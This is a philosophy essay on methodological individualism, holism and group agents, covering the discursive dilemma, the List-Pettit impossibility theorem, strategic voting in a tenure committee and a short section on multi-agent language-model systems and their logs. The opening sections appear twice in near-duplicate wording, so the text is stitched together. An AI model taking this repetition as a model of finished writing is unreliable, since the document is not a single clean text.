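# Methodological individualism and skepticism about group agents

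## What individualists about groups claim and what they deny

The ordinary sentence "The company believed the drug was safe" ascribes to a company what philosophers call an attitude: a belief, a desire or an intention. It is not obvious what would make the sentence true. It might be that most of the employees thought the drug was safe, that only the head of research did but her opinion was the one that counted, or that the board approved a safety report few of its members had read. Or the company itself might have had a belief, in much the same sense as a person does. Philosophers and social scientists have argued over such sentences since the late nineteenth century, and they also disagree about what groups are and how to explain what happens in them.

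A group attitude is a belief, desire or intention that someone ascribes to a group itself and not only to its members. Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists must explain social phenomena by the attitudes, actions and interactions of individuals. Methodological holism is the opposing view that some good social explanations must refer to groups, institutions or structures. Individualists have usually doubted that groups have attitudes, but this doubt does not follow from the definition of methodological individualism and needs a separate argument.

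### The doctrine from Weber to Watkins

The German sociologist Max Weber gave individualism its classic statement in the first chapter of *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber did not object to speaking of states, associations and business corporations as if they were persons. In sociology, however, he wanted to treat them as "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts of individual persons". An action, in Weber's sense, is behavior with a meaningful motive, which a sociologist can understand. Apologizing for a cough is an action, while the cough itself is mere behavior. A rising unemployment rate has no motive to understand. Weber built sociological explanation on individuals because he held that only they have intentional states (states of mind that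 are about something), a premise that believers in group minds would dispute.

Weber was blunter in a letter to the economist Robert Liefmann, which Van Bouwel quotes in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*. He said he had become a sociologist to end the "mischievous enterprise" of working with collectivist notions. But he also thought that when individual judges, officials and citizens believe that a state exists and that its laws are valid, this belief has a large effect on what they do.

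The term "methodological individualism" came into English from economics, in Schumpeter's *On the Concept of Social Value* (1909), a year after he used its German equivalent in a book. Schumpeter was responding to economists who said that society, rather than the individual, sets a value on goods. He argued that society has no brain or nerves and so cannot feel wants. In his view, talk of social value was "superfluous" where "interaction of individuals" would do, although it could serve some purposes as a "scientific fiction". He made an exception for a communistic society, where the whole community consciously asserts its wants and controls all the means of production. There he thought economists could properly speak of social wants, even if someone would have to determine somewhat artificially what they were. For Schumpeter, then, whether it made sense to credit a group with wants depended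 on how the group was organized. Hodgson points out in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* that Schumpeter meant the method to mark off the pure theory of economics and did not prescribe it to all social scientists.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, took up Weber's version in the 1940s. He thought a constant correlation between the date of the first frost and the price of wheat remained unintelligible until someone explained it by what farmers and buyers do when the harvest is short. He also recognized that people's actions can have results they don't intend. In his best-known illustration, each walker through a wood picks the easiest way and leaves it slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. Later individualists built explanations of this kind as computer simulations.

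The philosopher Karl Popper made the doctrine famous in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He held that we should always understand social phenomena as the result of human decisions, actions and attitudes, and never settle for an explanation in terms of states, nations or races. But he rejected Weber's reason for the doctrine, because he denied that understanding plays any special part in social science. If social scientists look for causes as physicists do, it is no longer clear why those causes must be individuals.

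Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins tried to fill the gap by distinguishing "half-way" explanations, which account for one large-scale phenomenon by another (inflation by full employment, for example), from "rock-bottom" explanations, which deduce the phenomenon from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. A rock-bottom explanation could refer to anonymous individuals with typical dispositions. Watkins thought human dispositions were the natural place to stop because they are familiar to everyone. But he allowed that a half-way explanation could be true and informative, so critics could ask why anyone needs a rock-bottom explanation when a half-way one is true and answers the question.

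### Three separate theses

In a single passage, Watkins moved from the claim that individual people are the ultimate constituents of the social world to a rule about how to explain social events. Hodgson finds the same step in Ludwig von Mises, who wrote that the hangman, and not the state, executes a criminal. Van Bouwel uses the term "ontological fallacy" for inferring how one must explain society from what it consists of. There are three distinct theses here.

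The ontological thesis is that groups are nothing over and above individuals and the relations among them. Methodological individualism proper is the explanatory thesis that social scientists must explain social facts by facts about individuals. The thesis about minds is that groups have no attitudes.

Suppose a historian is writing about the drug company. She grants that it consists only of people, their dealings with one another and the things they use. She finds that over ten years the company replaced every member of the safety board as they retired, and that each successive board reached the same judgment on the same grounds and defended it against critics. She concludes that the company went on selling the drug because it believed the drug was safe, and she thinks this is a better explanation than a list of who thought what in which year. She has accepted the ontological thesis and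 rejected the other two. Her position is consistent, just as it is consistent to hold that a person consists of cells and acts on beliefs. She may still be wrong, but the fact that companies consist of people is not enough to show it.

Many writers accept only the ontological claims of individualism. According to *methodological individualism today* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, these are the only individualist claims that are clearly plausible today.

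### What may count as a fact about an individual

The explanatory thesis is only as clear as the phrase "facts about individuals". Lukes (1968), in *Methodological individualism reconsidered*, arranged such facts on a scale from the least to the most social:

| Facts about an individual | What they presuppose |
|---|---|
| Genetic make-up, brain states | Neither consciousness nor any group |
| Aggression, gratification, response to a stimulus | Consciousness, but no group |
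| Cooperation, power, esteem | Some social context, but no particular institution |
| Cashing checks, saluting, voting | Particular institutions, such as banks, armies and elections |

Lukes used the scale to put the individualist in a dilemma. If explanations may include only facts from the upper three rows, the individualist must reject most of the explanations that historians, anthropologists and ordinary people accept, and has nothing to replace them with. Nobody had shown, for example, how to derive an economy from facts about the central nervous system. If explanations may also include facts like the cashing of checks, they presuppose the institution, since nobody can cash a check where there are no banks. The individualist would then allow talk of the bank teller but not of the bank, which Lukes dismissed as "a futile linguistic purism".

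The same applies to the drug company. "The head of research signed the safety report" presupposes a company, a post in it, and a rule about whose signature counts, even though it looks like a fact about one woman.

Hodgson made the related objection that individualists seldom make clear whether they want explanations in terms of individuals alone or in terms of individuals plus the relations between them. He could find no explanations of the first kind. Even the theory of a perfectly competitive market assumes that traders can communicate, that they own what they sell and that someone enforces contracts. An individualist might try to explain those rules by the choices of earlier individuals, but those individuals already lived under rules, and the regress has no end. Explanations of the second kind do exist, but social theorists typically define a social structure as a set of relations between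 individuals, so these explanations appeal to social structures as well as individuals. "Methodological structuralism" would then be just as good a name for the doctrine, which on this reading excludes very little.

Part of the individualist's answer is historical. In the published discussion *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio reply to Lukes that Weber and his predecessor Carl Menger used social concepts freely and always treated social phenomena as systems of interaction. They say Menger and Weber rejected the idea that social wholes exist and function independently of individuals, and that historical laws move people about like puppets. Lukes concedes that neither Menger nor Weber was a linguistic purist, but replies that individualists largely miss how people experience norms as external to them, constraining, and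 older than they are.

Individualism still excludes some explanations even when it admits relations between individuals. In the 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster examined the Marxist claim that capitalists keep a reserve army of the unemployed to hold down wages. For that to happen, each employer would have to stop hiring while further hiring was still profitable, and most of the benefit of lower wages would go to rival firms. The arrangement may well serve capitalists as a class, but no individual capitalist has a reason to bring it about, so the explanation fails without a further mechanism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, individualism also rules out or downgrades generalizations that rest on statistics alone.

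This seems to me the right answer for individualists, though it requires them to concede something. They can still demand a mechanism that works through individuals, including their roles and relations.

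## What individualists about groups claim and what they deny

A reporter, a shareholder or a prosecutor might say, "The company believed the drug was safe." The sentence ascribes to a company what philosophers call an attitude, such as a belief, a desire or an intention. It isn't obvious what would make the sentence true. Perhaps most of the employees thought the drug was safe. Perhaps only the head of research did, and her opinion was the one that counted. The board may have approved a safety report that few of its members had read. Or the company itself may have had a belief, much as a person does. Philosophers and social scientists have argued over such sentences since the late nineteenth century, and they also disagree about what groups are and how to explain what happens in them.

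A group attitude is a belief, desire or intention that someone ascribes to a group itself and not only to its members. Methodological individualism is the view that social scientists must explain social phenomena by the attitudes, actions and interactions of individuals. Methodological holism is the opposing view that some good social explanations must refer to groups, institutions or structures. Individualists have usually doubted that there are group attitudes, but this doubt does not follow from methodological individualism and needs a separate argument.

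### The doctrine from Weber to Watkins

The German sociologist Max Weber gave individualism its classic statement in the first chapter of *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber did not object to speaking of states, associations and business corporations as if they were persons. In sociology, however, he wanted to treat them as "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts of individual persons". His reason was that actions can be understood through their motives. He defined an action as behavior with a meaningful motive behind it, so a cough is only behavior, but apologizing for it is an action. A sociologist can understand the motive for an apology, but a rising unemployment rate has no motive to understand. Weber held that only individuals have intentional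 states (states of mind that are about something), so he based sociological explanation on individuals. Believers in group minds would dispute that only individuals have such states.

Weber was blunter in a letter to the economist Robert Liefmann, which Van Bouwel quotes in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*. He wrote that he had become a sociologist to end the "mischievous enterprise" of working with collectivist notions. But on Weber's account, ideas about groups, though held by individuals, can have a large effect on what people do, as does the belief of judges, officials and ordinary citizens that a state exists and that its laws are valid.

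The term "methodological individualism" came from economics. Schumpeter introduced it into English in *On the Concept of Social Value* (1909), a year after using its German equivalent in a book. Some economists had begun to say that society, not the individual, sets a value on goods. Schumpeter replied that society has no brain or nerves and so cannot feel wants. He thought talk of social value was "superfluous" where "interaction of individuals" would do, although it could serve some purposes as a "scientific fiction". He made one exception, for a communistic society in which the whole community consciously asserts its wants and controls all the means of production. There, he thought, economists could properly speak of social wants, even if someone would have to determine somewhat artificially what they were. For Schumpeter, then, whether a group could have wants depended on its organization.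 As Hodgson points out in *Meanings of Methodological Individualism*, Schumpeter meant the method to mark off the pure theory of economics, not to set a rule for all social scientists.

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, took up Weber's version in the 1940s. He thought that a constant correlation between the date of the first frost and the price of wheat was unintelligible until someone explained it by what farmers and buyers do when the harvest is short. He also accepted that people's actions can have results they don't intend. In one of his examples, each walker through a wood takes the easiest way and makes it slightly easier for the next, until there is a path that nobody planned. Later individualists built explanations of this kind as computer simulations.

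The philosopher Karl Popper made the doctrine famous in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He said we should always understand social phenomena as the result of human decisions, actions and attitudes, and never be satisfied with an explanation in terms of states, nations or races. He also dropped Weber's reason for the doctrine, since he denied that understanding plays any special part in social science. If social scientists look for causes just as physicists do, it is no longer clear why those causes must be individuals.

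Popper left the defense of methodological individualism to his student J. W. N. Watkins. Watkins distinguished "half-way" explanations, which account for one large-scale phenomenon by another (inflation by full employment, for example), from "rock-bottom" explanations, which deduce the phenomenon from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. A rock-bottom explanation did not have to identify the individuals and could rely on typical dispositions. He thought human dispositions were the natural place to stop because they are familiar to everyone. But he allowed that half-way explanations need not be false or meaningless. Critics used this concession to ask why anyone should look for a rock-bottom explanation when a half-way one is true and answers the question.

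### Three separate theses

Watkins moved in a single passage from the claim that individual people are the ultimate constituents of the social world to a rule about how to explain social events. Hodgson finds a similar confusion in the economist Ludwig von Mises, who wrote, under the heading of methodological individualism, that the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal. Van Bouwel uses the term "ontological fallacy" for inferring how society must be explained from what it consists of. There are three theses to distinguish.

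The ontological thesis is that groups are nothing over and above individuals and the relations among them. Methodological individualism proper is the explanatory thesis that social scientists must explain social facts by facts about individuals. The thesis about minds is that groups have no attitudes.

Suppose a historian is writing about the drug company. She grants that it consists of people, their dealings with one another and the things they use, and that nothing would remain without these. She also finds that every member of the safety board retired and was replaced over ten years, but that each successive board reached the same judgment on the same grounds and defended it against critics. She concludes that the company went on selling the drug because it believed the drug was safe, and she thinks this is a better explanation than a list of who thought what in which year. She accepts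 the ontological thesis and rejects the other two. Her position is consistent, just as it is consistent to hold that a person consists of cells and acts on beliefs. She may still be wrong, but the fact that companies consist of people is not enough to show it.

Some writers accept only the ontological claims of individualism. The Understanding Society blog post *methodological individualism today* (2012), for example, holds that these are the only individualist claims that are clearly plausible today.

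### What may count as a fact about an individual

The explanatory thesis is only as clear as the phrase "facts about individuals". Lukes (1968), in *Methodological individualism reconsidered*, arranged such facts on a scale from the least to the most social:

| Facts about an individual | What they presuppose |
|---|---|
| Genetic make-up, brain states | Neither consciousness nor any group |
| Aggression, gratification, response to a stimulus | Consciousness, but no group |
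| Cooperation, power, esteem | Some social context, but no particular institution |
| Cashing checks, saluting, voting | Particular kinds of institution, such as banks, armies and elections |

Lukes used the scale to put the individualist in a dilemma. If only the facts in the upper three rows may appear in an explanation, the individualist rejects most of the explanations that sociologists, anthropologists and ordinary people accept, and has nothing to replace them with. Nobody had given any indication, for instance, of how to derive a society's economic and historical setting from facts about the central nervous system. If facts like the cashing of checks may also appear, the explanation already presupposes institutions, since nobody can cash a check where there are no banks. The individualist would then allow talk of the bank teller but not of the bank, which Lukes dismissed as "a futile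 linguistic purism".

The same is true of the drug company. "The head of research signed the safety report" presupposes a company, a post in it, and a rule about whose signature counts, even though it looks like a fact about one woman.

Hodgson raised a related objection, that individualists seldom make clear whether they want explanations in terms of individuals alone or of individuals plus the relations between them. He argued that nobody has ever successfully explained a social phenomenon in terms of individuals alone. Even the economist's theory of market equilibrium assumes that traders can communicate, that they own what they sell and that someone enforces contracts. An individualist might try to explain those rules by the choices of earlier individuals, but those individuals also lived under rules, and the regress has no end. Explanations in terms of individuals plus relations do succeed,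 but social theorists typically define a social structure as a set of relations between individuals, so these explanations also rely on social structures. On this reading, the doctrine excludes very little and could just as well be called "methodological structuralism".

Individualists have replied partly by appealing to history. In the published discussion *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, by Lukes, Bulle and Di Iorio, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio maintain that Weber and his predecessor Carl Menger used social concepts freely and always treated social phenomena as systems of interaction. Menger and Weber rejected the ideas that social wholes exist and function independently of individuals and that historical laws move people like puppets. Lukes conceded that neither was a linguistic purist, but replied that the individualists whom Bulle and Di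 Iorio cited in their defense largely miss the influence of social structure on individuals, who experience norms as external, constraining and older than they are.

Individualists can also point to explanations that their doctrine excludes even when it admits relations between individuals. In the 1980s, the social theorist Jon Elster criticized the Marxist habit of explaining events by the interests of capital. One such explanation is that capitalists keep a reserve army of the unemployed in order to hold down wages. Each employer would have to stop hiring while further hiring was still profitable, and most of the benefit of lower wages would go to rival firms. The arrangement may well serve capitalists as a class, but no single capitalist has a reason to bring it about, so the explanation fails without a further mechanism.

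These replies keep the doctrine from being empty, but they also limit what it can rule out. The doctrine now demands only a mechanism that runs through individuals, including their roles and relations. An individualist who makes only this demand can no longer dismiss the company's belief on the ground that it involves posts, rules and procedures, because individualist explanations can now include them too.

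### What holists claim, and what both sides accept

Few social scientists call themselves holists, though many reason as holists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two theses, one of which is that social scientists cannot do without holist explanations, which refer to social phenomena. The vast majority of holists want individualist explanations too, and deny only that these are enough. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue for this view using the example of a rise in crime that follows a rise in unemployment. An individualist can list the people who lost their jobs, grew frustrated and turned to crime. The holist explanation carries different information, namely that if those people had not turned to crime, others in the same situation would have.

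The other thesis is that some holist explanations need no individual-level account beneath them. Van Bouwel's example, which the entry reports, is the question why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 and not in 1750. The answer is that by 1789, but not in 1750, the American war and competition with England had weakened the French state economically. Van Bouwel regards this answer as complete and thinks an account of what various Frenchmen came to believe would not improve it. Elster would disagree, since he thinks that explaining something means showing the mechanism behind it. Holists respond that people's actions also have underlying mechanisms, and that the demand, taken strictly, would take explanations all the way down to physics. Weber could answer that explanations stop at people because their motives are intelligible, but stopping there is harder to justify for someone who, like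 Popper, wants only causes.

Holist explanations can attribute attitudes to groups, but they don't have to. "The government called an election in May because it believed this would improve its chances" attributes a belief to a government. "Unemployment raised the crime rate" is also a holist explanation, though it attributes no attitudes to anyone.

The parties to these disputes agree on a good deal, which philosophers express with the notion of supervenience. Group-level facts supervene on individual-level facts if the group-level facts cannot differ unless some individual-level fact differs. In the entry's example, a football club cannot turn into a golf club while its members' beliefs and relations all stay the same. The dependence runs in only one direction, since members can come and go, and change many of their opinions, while the club remains a football club.

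Individualists and holists usually both accept supervenience. It implies that if two drug companies were alike in every fact about their people, relations and records, one could not believe the drug safe while the other did not. It leaves open whether that belief is real or explains anything. Individualists accept supervenience because it rules out social forces that exist independently of people. It also lets holists reject the old picture, which critics attribute to Hegel and Marx, of nations and societies that override their members, while still pointing out that many different arrangements of individuals would produce the same group-level fact. The political theorists Christian List and Kai Spiekermann, for example, accept supervenience but argue that some social outcomes call for holist explanations.

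### Realists and skeptics about group agents

Group-agent realism is the view that some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. For a realist, "the company believed the drug was safe" can be literally true of the company.

Realism about group agents is redundant if people can readily restate its claims about groups as claims about individuals, and non-redundant otherwise. Someone who considers it redundant may agree that a company had a belief, but say that this is shorthand for facts about the board, the research staff and their dealings with one another.

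Eliminativism about group agents is the view that there are no group attitudes and that serious explanations should not mention them. An eliminativist would want the historian to replace her sentence about the company with an account of its people.

Fictionalism about group agents is the view that talk of group attitudes is useful but not literally true. On this view, the historian can keep using her sentence, much as demographers speak of the average family.

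In what follows, a skeptic is anyone who denies that group attitudes add anything: the eliminativist, the fictionalist or the defender of redundancy. Schumpeter's short article contains early versions of all three positions: the missing brain, the scientific fiction and the superfluous expression. The positions are easy to confuse, and an argument against one may leave another untouched. Redundancy is probably the hardest to refute, because it denies nothing that the realist says, but it depends on the word "readily". Supervenience guarantees that facts about individuals fix the facts about the group, but not that anyone can state the group facts in terms of the individual ones. The best-known attempt to show that this can't be done starts from committees whose majority votes contradict one another.

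### Groups whose members are programs

Weber, Popper and Watkins assumed that the members of a group are human beings, but some groups now include language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is such a program running in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools that let it act. In each round, ordinary software gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces text, which may include a request to search a website, run code or send a message. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or a limit stops it.

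A system of several agents consists of two or more such loops that exchange messages or work on shared files. One agent may divide up a task, others may do the parts, and another may check the results. Often the same model runs in every loop, and the agents differ only in their instructions, their memories and the messages they have received. This leaves open whether the individuals are the loops or the one model behind them. Philosophers also dispute whether a language model has beliefs. A skeptic about the group can avoid this dispute by talking about the agents' states and outputs, but can no longer argue, as Weber did, from the contrast between individuals who plainly have minds and groups that do not.

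In another respect, the skeptic seems better off with a system of language-model agents, because engineers can keep a complete log of every agent's messages, actions and recorded reasoning steps. Nobody has a full record of what the drug company's employees thought and said to one another, and Watkins had to allow for anonymous individuals with typical dispositions. The roles and rules that troubled Lukes and Hodgson are often written into the agents' instructions too. A recorded reasoning step is text the model produced and may not match the computation behind its output, but the log still comes closer to Watkins's rock bottom than anything a historian of human institutions could hope for.

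How much a complete log helps the individualist depends on why one wanted holist explanations. Some holists have argued that evidence about individuals takes more time and money to gather than evidence about groups. A complete log weakens that argument, although someone still has to read it. Jackson and Pettit's argument does not rest on missing evidence. A log records what each agent did, but not which others would have done the same in its place. To find that out, an investigator must run the system again with some of the agents changed. If full records of the members let an investigator readily restate everything true about the group, the skeptic is right about AI collectives, whether or not the same is true of companies. Can an investigator do this from full records, or does the coordination among the agents leave something that only a statement about the group can express?

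## A tenure committee whose majority votes contradict each other

A university committee of three has to decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, a permanent post. Call its members Adams, Brown and Clark. They agree that she should get tenure if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher, and not otherwise. Having read her file, they hold these views:

| | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Tenure exactly if both? | Tenure? |
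|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Clark | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent. Brown thinks the candidate is a poor teacher, Clark thinks she is a poor researcher, and each therefore opposes tenure. But if the committee adopts the majority view on every question, it will hold that she meets the conditions for both teaching and research, that meeting both is enough for tenure, and that she should not get tenure.

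Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, uses this example to argue against group agents, but Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, had earlier used the same problem to argue for them. Pettit took it from two legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who had noticed that a court of three judges can contradict itself in the same way when deciding whether a defendant is liable. He called it the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that decides by discussing reasons. He thought that even groups whose members never agree on reasons would eventually face it. As a group's decisions accumulate, some of them will together imply an answer to a new question, and a majority may favor the opposite answer.

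### Why a better voting rule does not help

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can do everything the committee might want. Their theorem concerns rules that take in each member's judgments on a set of logically connected propositions and return the group's judgments on the same set. Moen quotes the four conditions they imposed, which come to this:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views the members might have, as long as each member is consistent and answers every question.
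- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are consistent too, and the group also answers every question.
- Anonymity: all members count equally, so it makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule meets all four conditions. The tenure committee shows why, if we take as given the members' unanimous view of what tenure requires. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of yes votes matters, and that a given number must have the same effect on every question. Research and teaching each have two yes votes, so the committee must answer both alike. To be consistent, it must then give the same answer on tenure, which has one yes vote, so one yes vote must have the same effect as two. But the proposition that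 she should get tenure has one yes vote, and its negation has two. The committee would therefore have to accept both or reject both, and either would be a contradiction.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. For example, if it votes on k propositions and adopts a judgment only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members agree, it will never contradict itself. Fewer than one in k members then dissent from each adopted judgment, so at least one member shares all of them, and that member is consistent. With three members, however, this rule requires unanimity, so the committee would reach no view on research, teaching or tenure.

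The contradiction also disappears if the members can line up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side of those who say no. The majority view is then always the view of the person in the middle. Adams, Brown and Clark cannot line up like this, because each is alone on one question, so all three would have to stand at an end. List and Pettit saw no good reason to expect such an alignment in real groups, even after long discussion. They also rejected giving some members more weight than others, which they thought undemocratic and wasteful of what the other members know, and chose to give up systematicity instead.

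### What the procedures deliver

Without systematicity, the committee can let its answers to some questions determine its answers to others. Under the premise-based procedure, the members vote on research and teaching, and the committee derives its tenure decision from the results. Both votes favor the candidate, so she gets tenure, although most members think she should not.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote directly on tenure and reject the candidate. The committee must then give up its favorable judgment of her research, her teaching, or both, but the procedure does not determine which. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, regards this as a failure to form beliefs one would expect an agent to have, and concludes that the premise-based procedure gives realists a stronger case.

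A group that follows the premise-based procedure can even adopt a judgment that every member rejects. In one of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay raise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Forgo the raise? |
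|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Premise-based result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the workers discuss the raise and then vote on it directly, they unanimously keep it. They give it up if a chairperson instead calls for a show of hands on each of the three considerations and derives the decision from the results. Pettit remarks that both are familiar ways of running a meeting.

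### The argument that the judgment belongs to the group

List and Pettit use cases like these to argue for non-redundant realism. A group needs consistent judgments to pursue goals effectively over time. If it follows its members' opinions on each question separately, its judgments may be inconsistent, so it must sometimes adopt a judgment that most of its members reject. Which judgment it adopts depends on its procedure, so two tenure committees with identical sets of member opinions can reach opposite judgments on whether the candidate deserves tenure. List and Pettit conclude that such a group forms its own attitudes, and that one cannot readily restate them as attitudes of its members.

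The argument relies on a functionalist view of the mind, on which something counts as a belief because of what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of, so it doesn't require a group spirit. It is also compatible with supervenience. In *Group Agency and Supervenience*, List and Pettit (2008) hold that the group's judgment on a proposition depends on the members' whole sets of judgments, not just their judgments about that proposition. To work out the committee's view on tenure under the premise-based procedure, one has to look at the columns for research and teaching.

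The dilemma alone does not show that a consistent group has a mind. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, argues that Pettit also has to show that group minds are indispensable. Pettit might mean that a good theory of society needs them, but Roth finds that he says little about which theory, and individualists have theories of their own. On another reading, group minds are indispensable in practice, because people who want to achieve something together have to hold their group to consistent judgments. This reading does not rely on any social theory, but Pettit still has to explain why it is rational for a worker to give up a raise that he and all his colleagues voted to keep.

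### The procedure as a fact about the members

Individualists can reply that the two tenure committees differ at the individual level. In one, the chair counts the votes on research and teaching, and the members treat the matter as settled. In the other, the chair counts the votes on tenure. The members have the same opinions of the candidate, but they do different things and accept different rules. Individualist explanations may include roles and rules, so individualists can mention this difference, and they can state it easily. Under the premise-based procedure, the committee holds that she deserves tenure exactly when at least two members vote that she is a good researcher and at least two vote that she is a good teacher.

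Realists can answer that real groups are seldom so simple. Suppose the committee decides its three questions one at a time, by majority vote, and treats its earlier answers as binding. The candidate gets tenure if the committee decides that question last. Otherwise she doesn't, and the committee gives a negative answer to whichever of research and teaching it considers later. So what the committee believes depends on the order of the questions as well as on the members' opinions. After ten years of such meetings, nobody could work out its beliefs from a survey of the members without also reading the minutes.

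But the minutes are a record of what individuals did. The theorem refutes the simple individualist view that a group believes whatever most of its members believe, but not versions of individualism that count procedures and past votes among the facts about members. Against those versions, realists have to rely on the word "readily" and argue that a restatement covering ten years of minutes can't be made readily. That is plausible for an old committee, but much less so for Adams, Brown and Clark, whose case fits in a small table.

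Pettit prefers a procedure without a fixed order of priority. The members take a trial vote, see that the results conflict, and discuss which judgment to change before they vote again. List and Pettit describe these members as parts of a group mind that reflects on its own attitudes. Moen thinks they are only people bargaining, each responding to how the others have voted, and that this procedure supports no more than redundant realism. If he is right, the case for non-redundant realism depends on groups that apply a mechanical rule, and those are the groups whose judgments an individualist can most easily derive from the votes.

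### Whether "depends on" has one meaning

In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Sylvan (2012) accepts that there are group agents but argues that List and Pettit's inference to their non-redundancy is invalid. List and Pettit start from the claims that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often "depend on" its members' attitudes to other propositions. Sylvan objects that "depend on" is ambiguous, and that the only reading that makes the second claim true has no bearing on whether group beliefs can be readily reduced to facts about individuals.

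The ambiguity is between what produces a group's belief and what the belief consists in. The votes on research and teaching produced the committee's belief that the candidate deserves tenure, but it does not follow that the belief consists in those votes. A person's belief that it is raining, for example, does not consist in the sound on the roof that led her to it. Sylvan suggests that a group's belief in a proposition may consist in its members' having some attitude weaker than belief toward that same proposition. Brown can accept, for the purposes of committee business, that the candidate deserves tenure, and sign the letter to the dean, without believing it. If most members accept it in this way, the committee's belief could consist in that simple fact about individuals. This would also explain how a group can believe what hardly anyone in it believes.

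Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, summarizes List and Pettit's response that groups can form beliefs in many ways, and that members accept a belief only after the group has formed it, so the belief cannot reduce to their acceptance. This has some force, because if the committee's rules settle the matter when the chair reads out the count, the committee has reached its judgment before Brown has accepted anything. But suppose that after the count Brown and Clark refuse to sign the letter, and Adams cannot send it alone. It would be odd to say that the committee still believes the candidate deserves tenure. At the least, a group's judgment needs some acceptance by members to last. This does not establish Sylvan's stronger claim that the judgment consists entirely of members' acceptance, but it does mean that the realist needs more than the fact that acceptance came later.

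### Members who vote strategically

The arguments so far assume that members vote as they think. Moen denies that we can expect this, and argues that without sincere voting the group loses control of its own attitudes. He borrows Franz Dietrich and Christian List's distinction between outcome-oriented and reason-oriented preferences. Members with outcome-oriented preferences care most about the conclusion, in this case whether the candidate gets tenure. Those with reason-oriented preferences care most about the premises, and want the committee to judge her research and teaching as they do. Moen also assumes that members know how many votes each side will get and which procedure the committee will use if the results conflict.

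Suppose that Brown and Clark care about the outcome and the committee uses the premise-based procedure. If everyone votes sincerely, the candidate will get tenure, which neither Brown nor Clark wants. So Brown votes against her research despite thinking it is good, and Clark does the same with her teaching. Both premises fail by two votes to one, and she doesn't get tenure. Either insincere vote would have been enough to deny it. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Brown and Clark can vote sincerely against tenure, so the committee reaches the same decision under both procedures.

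Now suppose that they care about the reasons. Under the premise-based procedure, they have no motive to lie, so they vote sincerely on research and teaching, both premises pass, and the candidate gets tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, an honest vote against tenure would force the committee to withdraw a favorable judgment of her research or her teaching. Moen argues that Brown and Clark will therefore vote for tenure, against their own opinion, to protect their views of the premises, so she gets tenure under this procedure too. He finds the same pattern for a third procedure, which picks the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' votes. He concludes that the members' preferences determine what the committee believes, and that the procedure, which was supposed to make the group autonomous, has no effect.

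The case of reason-oriented members under the conclusion-based procedure is weaker than the others. Brown thinks the candidate is a good researcher and a poor teacher. If he helps her get tenure, the committee will hold that she is good at both, which matches his view only on research. Whether he gains by lying depends on what the committee would hold about the premises if it turned her down. Suppose its rule is to withdraw its favorable judgment of her teaching. Then an honest vote gives Brown exactly the judgments he believes, and he has no reason to lie. Clark disagrees with both of those judgments, so he gains by voting for tenure, and he and Adams form a majority for it. Moen's result still holds, but with one member lying instead of two. If the rule is instead to withdraw both favorable judgments, the committee will agree with Brown and Clark on one premise each, however the vote goes.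 Neither then has a clear reason to lie, and the candidate may well not get tenure.

A committee whose members have different preferences is a harder case for Moen. He notes that it would still reach consistent judgments, but its decision can depend on the procedure. Suppose that Brown cares about the outcome, Clark cares about the reasons, and the rule about teaching still applies. Under the premise-based procedure, Brown votes against the candidate's research, as Clark honestly does, and the candidate is denied tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, Clark votes for tenure, as Adams honestly does, and the candidate receives it.

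| How Brown and Clark vote | Premise-based | Conclusion-based, with the rule about teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Both sincerely | Tenure | No tenure |
| Both for the outcome they want | No tenure | No tenure |
| Both for the reasons they hold | Tenure | Tenure |
| Brown for the outcome, Clark for the reasons | No tenure | Tenure |

The procedure makes a difference in every row except the middle two, where Brown and Clark care about the same kind of thing. Real committees probably include people of both kinds.

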